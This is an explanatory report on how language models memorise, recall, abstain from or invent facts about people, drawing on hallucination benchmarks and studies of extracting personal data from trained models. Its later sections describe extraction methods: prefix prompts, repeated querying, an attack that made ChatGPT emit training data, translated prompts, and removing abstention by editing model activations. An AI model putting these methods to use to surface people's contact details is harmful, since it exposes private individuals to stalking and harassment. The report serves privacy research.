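Experiments with invented people give researchers control, but they don't establish whether real models behave the same way. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the data the models were trained on. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when around 10,000 did.

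People with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not simply harder. The researchers also tested the effect of relevant documents directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did poorly on questions that originally had few.

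The relevant count is the number of documents that mention both the person and the fact. When fewer than five documents contained both a question's subject and its answer, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. A thousand pages about Tolliver's planning decisions would therefore do little to teach a model her birthday. The counts are approximate, because only about 60 per cent of a sample of matching documents contained relevant information and only a third contained enough to answer the question.

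BLOOM is an old model, but newer work supports the relationship. *NanoKnow* (2026) examined nanochat, a small model with public training data, and found that it was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the form of a name also matters. Accuracy in Pythia-12B, another model with public training data, rose with the number of times a person or thing was mentioned in the exact form used in the question. It also rose with the total number of mentions under any name, which was the better predictor. A model that mostly encountered "M. Tolliver" might do worse on a question about "Maren Tolliver", but the mentions under her initial would still help.

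Model size can partly make up for a lack of mentions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked the authors, titles and other details. They fitted the results from 16 of the models with the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of academic works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. Because the formula uses logarithms, each tenfold increase has about the same effect in the middle of the range. A tenfold increase in the number of works raised quality by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families. By these estimates, a topic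 would need roughly 600 times as many works to match the gain from a model ten times larger.

The two factors explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. The formula cannot predict whether a model will name a particular person, because a reference contains much more than a name and S measures the coverage of a topic. But Smith and colleagues show that frequency still mattered in models far larger than those in the biography experiments, up to 405 billion parameters.

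### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts. They assumed that a model answers wrongly because it never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model might instead have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

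Researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that came before the fact in the article and had it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. To check retrieval, they removed the surrounding text and asked four questions, two in the article's order and two in reverse. The fact counted as retrievable if the model met the same standard on each question.

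GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this measure, but could not retrieve 25 to 33 per cent of them without generating intermediate reasoning. The gap between popular and obscure subjects was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for retrieval. Reversed questions were also harder, which indicates that the reversal problem persisted in leading models in late 2025. But when given four possible answers, the models did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones.

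Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts it had stored but could not retrieve directly, and helped most with obscure and reversed facts. One failed question is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a name. A chatbot might fail to name the town clerk when it answers immediately, but succeed after writing out what it has learned about Tarnmouth council, or after the user suggests Tolliver's name along with a few others.

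These results do not apply directly to private individuals. Every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training data, and even an obscure article usually concerns someone better documented than a small-town clerk. The storage test also gives the model a long passage of context, which may help it work out an answer that it had not stored separately. Calderon and colleagues show that retrieval is the main obstacle for well-documented facts in large models, but a model may have stored nothing usable about someone who appears on a single page.

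### How a model comes to answer or decline

When a model cannot retrieve a fact, it may decline to answer or make up an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at each outcome. Anthropic's researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to become active for a recognisable concept such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They then estimated how the features influenced one another and the model's next word.

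Their main example was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays, to which the model replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. The process had four main parts:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default, whatever the question.
2. The name activated features for unfamiliar names, which strengthened the "can't answer" features.
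3. At the same time, the word "sport" activated features that favoured naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features had the stronger effect on the next word, so the reply began with an apology.

When the researchers asked the model about Michael Jordan, features associated with the basketball player activated other features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". This model therefore abstains by default, and recognising a name suppresses that default.

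The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words that suggested uncertainty. However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

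*Partial familiarity.* The default of declining to answer can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the default. Once the model began to answer, a well-known paper in Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features, the model declined to answer.

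By the same process, a model that had encountered Tolliver's name in many planning notices, but never her birthday, might start to answer a question about her birthday and invent a date. A complete stranger's name would be more likely to leave the default in place. The people most exposed to invented details may therefore be those whose names a model recognizes without having learned much about their lives.

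The question about the town clerk poses a further difficulty because it contains the name of a town but no personal name for the model to recognise. If a familiar town can suppress the default as a familiar person can, a model could make up a clerk for a well-known city and abstain for Tarnmouth. Anthropic's researchers did not test this, but some evidence suggests that familiarity works similarly for places and people.

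In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found internal signals in other models that distinguish familiar athletes and films from unfamiliar ones. They located the signals in a base model, before its training as a chatbot, and showed that changing them affected whether the chatbot version declined to answer. Chatbot training had apparently repurposed existing signals. The signals also disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry a person's details to the point where it produces the answer, so they affect retrieval as well as the decision to reply.

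A model can recognize a name and still give a wrong answer about it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a test of similar features in several languages. In Arabic, the small Gemma model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing its familiarity features affected this false answer in much the same way as a true one.

Models also don't necessarily use this signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined Polish language models that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, even though their internal activity marked the names as unfamiliar with near-perfect accuracy. Only the largest of these models ever declined to write a biography, and it did so twice. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but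 also for 7 of 42 well-known ones. The Polish models had the information they needed to decline, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to respond to it.

The signal in that study followed the same pattern for cities, writers and musicians as for athletes. It could not separate obscure real people from invented ones, so "I have no record of this person" may mean only that the name is unfamiliar to the model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system relying on familiarity would abstain more often when asked about lesser-known people. Researchers could alter a model's internal activity to suppress abstention as easily as to induce it, so anyone who can modify a downloaded model may be able to remove this safeguard.

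Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on the kind of detail requested. For some relations, a simple formula can turn the model's representation of a subject into a plausible answer, even if the model has learned nothing about that subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested invented subjects on 15 relations and found that made-up answers were more common for these relations. A model may therefore decline to answer one question about a person it has learned nothing about, but make up an answer to another.

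Anthropic's researchers call replies like the one about Batkin refusals, although they are abstentions. The same study found different features behind refusals of harmful requests, such as a request for an advertisement that recommends a toxic mixture of bleach and ammonia. It did not examine requests for private details. A chatbot that withholds Tolliver's home address may be using either mechanism, or both.

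## How often current models name people correctly, decline or guess

Developers and outside testers ask released models large sets of questions with known answers and measure how often the models answer correctly, decline or guess. Most of these questions concern general knowledge, but PersonQA consists of questions about people. OpenAI built it from publicly available facts to try to elicit hallucinations.

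### PersonQA

OpenAI has published PersonQA results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing and risks. For each model, it reports accuracy (how often the model answered correctly) and a hallucination rate. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* of April 2025, as reprinted by Willison (2025), a software developer. The other two columns are calculated from those two.

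| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder | Share of answers given that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The PersonQA percentages are probably shares of all the questions, with abstentions making up the remainder. OpenAI describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, but if the percentages covered only those answers, each model's two figures would add up to 100, and they do not.

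On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions than the older o1, but also 17 more wrong ones, because it rarely abstained. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says o4-mini's poor result was expected, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. That would explain its low accuracy, but not why it abstained so seldom. Per 100 questions, o1 abstained on 37 of the 53 it did not get right, and o4-mini on only 16 of 64.

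All three models are now several generations old. As far as Willison could tell in 2025, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders cannot know how famous the people in it are, or whether any question describes a person and asks for their name.

OpenAI's next generation of models abstained more, at least on SimpleQA. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that a small GPT-5 model gave wrong answers about 26 per cent of the time, roughly a third of o4-mini's rate.

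### Errors with and without web search

OpenAI has since reported another measure, the share of replies that contain incorrect information, in the hallucinations section of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the highest figures in that section are 5.8 per cent with web browsing and 10.9 per cent without.

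Browsing roughly halved the errors, but it helps only when a suitable page exists, and these figures are not specific to questions about people. They also can't be compared with PersonQA scores, because one reply may contain many statements and PersonQA was designed to provoke errors.

A developer's own figures can also change with the details of the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its web page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for the model. About three hours later the figure was 2 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The same revision lowered the rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

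That same month, an outside test found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent. The two results are compatible because the outside test uses difficult questions and calculates the rate differently.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched that test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It measures what a model can recall. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero for abstaining. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

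The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often the model guessed, rather than declined, on the questions it did not answer correctly. As Zieminski points out, it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent. Of the other 50 questions, it answers about 30 wrongly and declines about 20. It has then given about 80 answers, of which 37 per cent are wrong. If a is the accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the general formula is

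share of given answers that are wrong = h(1 − a) ÷ (a + h(1 − a))

The next table applies it to four leading models from autumn 2026. Each model was at its highest available "effort" setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. The "declined" column includes any partial answers.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
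|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 66 (assumed) | 20 | 14 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 (implied) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The figures for the Gemini models and the hallucination rate for Opus come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus's accuracy of about 65 per cent is calculated from that rate and its net score of 48. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rate but only a rank for accuracy, second to Claude Fable 5.2. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 66 per cent, the score of Opus 5.5 at a slightly lower effort setting. If the true figure is 68 per cent, about 22 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong instead of 23.

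The models differ much more in whether they guess or decline when they don't know an answer than in how much they know. Opus gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. A user who can check every answer may prefer Opus, but Carbon is better for someone like Colin Thorsby, whom a wrong answer could name as a former town clerk.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. With one point deducted per error, Carbon leads Argon by 54 to 46. With three points deducted, Carbon would have about 44, Argon 42 and Opus 13. With nine, Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would have 16 and Opus would be below −90. These calculations assume that the models' answers would stay the same, although a model told about a heavier penalty might abstain more.

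A low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1 per cent.

Anthropic has used a similar test, called 100Q-Hard, without web search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model answered 60.1 per cent of the questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9 per cent. The remaining 27 per cent were wrong, which is 31 per cent of the answers it gave. By Artificial Analysis's definition, its hallucination rate would be about 68 per cent, because it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got only 41 per cent right.

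### Changes over the past year

In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the end of October 2026, the highest score was 54. The firm behind the benchmark had removed questions that had become too easy, so models may have improved more than the rise in scores.

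On the original version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, or about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 63 per cent and a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 19 wrong answers. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5, it would have given about 32. Roughly 13 of the 18 fewer wrong answers therefore came from abstaining more often, and 5 from knowing more.

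The trend does not always continue from one release to the next. On the revised questions, the rate rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for its successor. Google's rate rose from 4 per cent with Argon to 11 per cent with the more accurate Carbon.

Comparisons between the two versions of the test are less reliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the revision lowered net scores by only 2 points on average, but Argon's hallucination rate was 15 per cent on the old questions and 4 per cent on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. A model's rate therefore depends partly on the questions, and it could be different for questions about people.

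### Applying the results to private people

AA-Omniscience has no domain for people, and PersonQA uses publicly available facts, so neither benchmark shows how often a chatbot would name a small-town official correctly. The chatbot would almost certainly answer fewer of those questions correctly, which changes what a given hallucination rate means in practice.

Suppose a tester asks a model for the names of 100 town clerks from the 1990s, and the model can recall two. With a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, it would decline about 40 questions and give about 60 names, 58 of them wrong. A model that is right about two-thirds of the time on a benchmark could thus be wrong nearly every time it names an obscure person. With a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, the tester's model would give only about six names, though four of them would still be wrong.

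This example assumes the rate stays the same for obscure people. It could be lower, because models tend to decline when a name is unfamiliar, or higher, if something in the question is familiar enough to prompt a guess.

Scores also depend on the direction of the question. A test can include many people and still measure only whether a model can go from a name to a birthplace or an employer. Because of the reversal curse, scores from such a test may overstate how well the model can produce a name from those facts.

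AA-Omniscience does not distinguish a model that lacks an answer from one that withholds it. This matters little for questions about tax law or chemistry, but a low hallucination rate on questions about private people could have either cause. Researchers have to try to extract the information to find out whether a model that declines has memorised it.

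## Attempts to extract names and contact details from trained models

Researchers test extraction in two main ways. Some have a model generate a large amount of text and search it for passages from the training data. Others start with a detail they know was in the training data, such as a phone number, and try to prompt the model to produce it. Searching generated text can prove that a model has memorised personal details, but it cannot show what share of the training data it memorised. Testing known details measures how often the model reproduces them, though the result depends heavily on which details the researchers choose and what they put in the prompt.

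### Early tests on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 samples of text and used statistical measures to select 1,800 that looked memorised. For one measure, they compared the probability GPT-2 gave a text with how much an ordinary compression program could shorten it, and looked for text that was highly probable but hard to compress. After searching the web and having OpenAI check the training data, the researchers counted 604 of the 1,800 samples as memorised.

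Of those 604 memorised passages, 46 (about 8 per cent) named individuals outside national and international news. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals, so private contact details appeared in under 3 per cent of the passages. The researchers had selected these passages because they looked memorised, so the figures do not show how often GPT-2 would output someone's details in ordinary use.

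GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document. It also reproduced content that had since disappeared from the web, so taking down a page does not remove its text from a model already trained on it. In one output, GPT-2 described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. A model can thus combine memorised and invented details in the same sentence, and the correct details may make a false accusation more believable.

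Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested the GPT-3.5 Turbo model behind ChatGPT. Their attack made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its training data. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they identified memorised passages by comparing the output with about nine terabytes of public web text.

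The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs produced under attack for personal details, including names, birthdays, addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised details in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. When an output appeared to contain personal details, they were real in 85.8 per cent of cases. The paper puts the number of people affected in the dozens.

Ordinary prompts recovered far less. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that the model had reproduced under attack and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent of the passages exactly, while a related OpenAI model, trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75 per cent. Chat training had apparently made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

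GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 16.9 per cent figure should not be applied to current chatbots. Many later researchers have used open models with public training data, so they can check what each model was trained on and test it without interference from a chatbot's refusals.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of repetition using one web page in GPT-2's training data. The page linked to Reddit discussions, each with a random six-character code, and repeated some links much more often than others. The full-size GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million parameters reproduced only some of these, and one with 117 million reproduced none. A model could not have guessed the random codes, so reproducing them is good evidence of memorisation. The result also shows that repetition within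 a single page can be enough. If one council page printed Tolliver's number under each of 40 notices, a model might memorise it even if no other page contained it.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on text containing personal details and then had them generate new text. A detail that occurred twice as often in the fine-tuning data appeared about twice as often in the generated text. Some details appeared even though they occurred only once in the fine-tuning data.

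Larger models generally memorise more. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same public dataset, the Pile. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of the personal details tested exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6 per cent. The increase came mostly from email addresses and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Each model reproduced only two to six phone numbers, too few to show a clear trend.

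Extraction also succeeds more often when the prompt repeats more of the text that came before the detail in the training data. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on email addresses from the Pile. When prompted with the 150 tokens that preceded each address, the model produced the right address for 21.5 per cent of people. Lengthening the prompt to 100 tokens gave most of the benefit.

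Small changes in a prompt can also affect how much memorised text a model reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the opening digits of pi, it continued correctly up to the 25th digit. When the prompt also said that the number was pi, GPT-2 got 799 digits right. Measured extraction rates can therefore understate how much a model has memorised.

### Two very different rates

Two papers published in 2026 report very different rates of memorisation for contact details. Subramani and colleagues recovered 13.6 per cent of 483 contact details from Pythia-6.9B. Luo and colleagues recovered 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers from mGPT3-13B, a multilingual model. Both teams tested for verbatim memorisation, using each model's most likely continuation.

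| | Subramani and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Luo and colleagues, mGPT3-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses recovered | 42 of 214 (19.6%) | 527 of about 48,800 (1.08%) |
| Phone numbers recovered | 6 of 142 (4.2%) | 118 of about 51,000 (0.23%) |
| IP addresses recovered | 18 of 127 (14.2%) | Not tested |
| Training data | The Pile | mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages |
| Preceding text in the prompt | Up to 80 tokens | 100 tokens |

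The counts for Pythia and the totals for mGPT are calculated from the published percentages. The mix of details does not explain the disagreement, because Pythia's rate is about 18 times as high as mGPT's for both email addresses and phone numbers.

*Definitions.* The 1.08 per cent figure from Luo and colleagues is their result before controlling for cues. Both teams required an exact match. One difference that could matter is that Luo and colleagues stopped the model after 15 tokens, which would cut off a long address. To explain the whole gap, that limit would have to cut off about 17 of every 18 correct addresses, which seems unlikely.

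Luo and colleagues tested 32 languages, and weak results in some of them may have lowered the average. The rate was also low for English text, from which mGPT3-13B recovered 21 of 2,000 email addresses, or 1.05 per cent. For Finnish and Swedish, it was just over 3 per cent.

Three teams have tested GPT-J on email addresses from the Pile. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used general web pages. The other two teams used emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse.

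| Team | Email addresses tested on GPT-J | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Nakka and colleagues | 308, from the Enron emails | 21.5% |
| Nazare and colleagues | 4,695, from general web pages | 15.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | About 35,000, from the Enron emails | 0.95% |

The same model produced rates that differ by a factor of more than 20, even on emails from the same company. Differences between Pythia and mGPT may contribute to the disagreement, but gaps this large can occur with a single model.

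*Samples.* The choice of details is therefore the most likely main cause, perhaps together with the limit on output length. Subramani and colleagues sampled from every place in the Pile where their software detected a personal detail. An address that occurs 1,000 times is much more likely to enter such a sample than one that occurs once, and the model is also more likely to memorise it. Their sample covered five kinds of text, including academic papers and dialogue, without weighting each kind by its share of the Pile. Luo and colleagues selected passages that contained an email address, a phone number and a name clearly linked to them. Many of those passages may be contact pages for people and businesses that rarely appear on the web. Running one team's sample through the other team's procedure would show how much each factor contributes.

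Until then, neither 13.6 per cent nor 1 per cent can serve as a general rate for language models. Even the lower rate could involve many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that email addresses occur about 12.6 million times in the Pile, and 1 per cent of that is 126,000, although many of these repeat the same address. A low rate alone therefore does not settle whether a model contains personal data in the legal sense.

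### Telling memory from a good guess

Luo and colleagues argue that even their low rates overstate memorisation, because a prompt often contains most of the answer. Their cue score, c, measures this overlap. It was 0.86 in the earlier example, where the prompt contained a fax number one digit away from Tolliver's phone number.

For an email address, they calculate c separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com". They then take an average weighted by length:

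c = (n × c₁ + d × c₂) ÷ (n + d)

Here n and d are the numbers of characters in the two parts, and c₁ and c₂ are their separate scores. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Maren Tolliver is" and the correct answer is a Gmail address with her full name as the username. All 13 letters of the name are in the prompt, so c₁ is 1. The five-letter domain, "gmail", shares four letters with the word "email", so c₂ is 0.8. The overall score is (13 + 4) ÷ 18, or 0.94. A model could produce this address even if Tolliver did not appear in its training data. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" in English prompts makes models more likely to produce Gmail addresses.

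In mGPT3-13B, the average cue was 0.90 for email addresses the model recovered and 0.50 for those it did not. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the recovery rate fell to almost zero. Half of the recovered phone numbers came from French text, where many numbers were near-duplicates of others in the prompt. Still, at least three of the 645 recovered details had a cue of 0.33 or lower, including an email address in Belarusian text with a cue of zero.

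The researchers also tested associative memorisation, with prompts that gave a name and sometimes one other detail. The model recovered 0.06 per cent of email addresses, and about four in five of these were Gmail addresses. It recovered fewer than 0.01 per cent of phone numbers, and in each case the prompt included an email address that already contained the digits.

General requests for lists of contact details produced mostly invented ones. Of the roughly 48,000 email addresses that mGPT3-13B generated, 140 matched real ones in its training data, as did about 2,000 of the 740,000 phone numbers. About one entry in 350 was therefore real, and anyone using such a list would have to work out which.

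### Whether cue control discards real memories

Many people's email addresses contain their names, so a strict limit on cues excludes a large share of the addresses that a model could have memorised. If a model could guess Tolliver's address from the cues in the prompt, the test would not count it, even if the model had memorised the address from 50 council pages and recalled it from memory.

A comparison with unseen data gives stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on 16,826 passages containing personal details that did not occur in mGPT's training data. At each cue level, the model recovered details from these passages almost as often as from its training data. If it had relied heavily on memory for high-cue details, it should have recovered them noticeably more often from the training data. For this model, cue control therefore probably excludes few successes that depended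 on memory.

That conclusion may not hold for other models. In the rerun with GPT-J, the difference in average cue between recovered and unrecovered addresses was smaller, 0.77 against 0.55. Subramani and colleagues did not control for cues, so some of Pythia's successes may have been guesses. The 18 IP addresses are harder to explain as guesses, because IP addresses are not based on people's names. But a server log may repeat the same IP address on every line, so the model could have copied it from the prompt.

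Nakka and colleagues provide better evidence that GPT-J had memorised addresses, although they were guarding against a different problem. Their source list had 3,333 people but only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common domains covered 45 per cent of the people. If a prompt included some people's addresses as examples, a model could reuse those domains for others. To prevent this, the researchers kept only one person per domain. They also removed unclear names, which left 308 people for the tests. Given only a name, and many attempts, GPT-J produced the right address for 43 of them (14 per cent). Each of the 43 had a different domain, so adding a name to a popular email provider's domain could explain very few of the correct answers.

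### Asking many times

Nakka and colleagues reached that 14 per cent figure by asking GPT-J up to 256 times for each person and counting a success if the right address appeared at least once. Their main results for the model were as follows.

| What the prompt contained | Best result with one query | Right at least once in many queries |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
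| The name, plus other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440 queries) |
| The text that preceded the address in training | 15.6% | 39.0% (256 queries) |

The paper's headline finding, that repeated queries can raise extraction up to fivefold, comes from the first row, but the size of the increase depends on which single-query figure is used for comparison. The single-query figures in the first and last rows come from outputs that the software picked partly at random. When the researchers took the model's most likely output instead, one query recovered 3.9 per cent of addresses from the name and 21.5 per cent from the preceding text. Compared with those figures, repeated queries raised extraction by factors of about 3.6 and 1.8.

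A person who asks 256 times gets up to 256 answers and has to work out which one is right. Nakka and colleagues point out that an attacker could check an address by sending a message to it. For someone trying to avoid a former partner, a list that includes the right address may be nearly as harmful as a single correct answer. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A test on people absent from the training data would show how many of the extra successes were guesses.

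Fine-tuning made extraction much easier. After two passes through the text of the Enron emails, GPT-J gave the right address for 20.8 per cent of people in one query based on the name alone, and for 58.1 per cent in 256 queries. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence could face a much higher risk than the rates for pretrained models suggest. Luo and colleagues found that recovery is rare, but they tested only what models memorise in pretraining.

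### Prompts in another language

Nazare and colleagues examined whether models reveal personal details from English text when prompted in another language. From the general web pages in the Pile, they took passages that each led up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number. They used a translation model to put these passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for a sample of 600 translations and found none, so the models had probably not trained on the translated text.

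English prompts recovered the most details from each of the seven models. With the multilingual Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, translated prompts recovered up to 91 per cent as many Twitter handles as English prompts, up to 69 per cent as many email addresses and up to 29 per cent as many phone numbers. With GPT-J and two other models trained mainly on English, the highest figures were 45, 17 and 4 per cent. These percentages compare totals, so French prompts may have recovered some details that English prompts did not.

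In the English tests, GPT-J recovered 16.5 per cent of phone numbers, 15.5 per cent of email addresses and 11.3 per cent of Twitter handles. Phone numbers had the highest recovery rate in five of the seven models. The paper describes them as the hardest details to extract and handles as the easiest, which is true of the raw counts, but the researchers tested only 3,000 phone numbers, compared with 4,695 email addresses and 9,005 handles. With translated prompts, phone numbers were usually the hardest to recover, as the paper says.

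Rewording a passage reduced extraction more than translating it did, at least for the multilingual models. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts in English, the models gave a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original wording. When the paraphrases were in another language, the models gave about a tenth as many. These results suggest that much of the memorised information is tied to the passage it appeared in, as it was for the invented people with only one biography.

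The model may also be guessing addresses from cues in the prompt, because translation leaves names and usernames unchanged. A model that can build an email address from "Maren Tolliver" in an English sentence can do the same in an Italian one. Guessing doesn't explain the drop after paraphrasing as easily if the paraphrases kept the names. But a paraphrase might also lose the words that signal that an email address comes next, and the model may then not produce one at all.

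Under either explanation, a multilingual model that gives out a personal detail in English may also give it out in Spanish, so testing a chatbot in only one language before its release can miss a weakness in another.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means estimating whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Carlini and colleagues used early versions to choose which GPT-2 outputs to check for memorisation. When they selected 100 freely generated outputs by probability alone, only 9 proved to be memorised. Selecting outputs by comparing GPT-2's probability with the text's compressed size raised that to 59.

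The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a test detects whether a text was in the training data. It is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Lukas and colleagues reached 0.96 on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on court cases. They also tended to be able to recover removed names from the sentences that this test identified easily.

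Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting whether passages containing email addresses were in mGPT's training data. The methods mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen passages, they identified only 1.3 to 1.7 per cent of the passages that mGPT3-13B had trained on.

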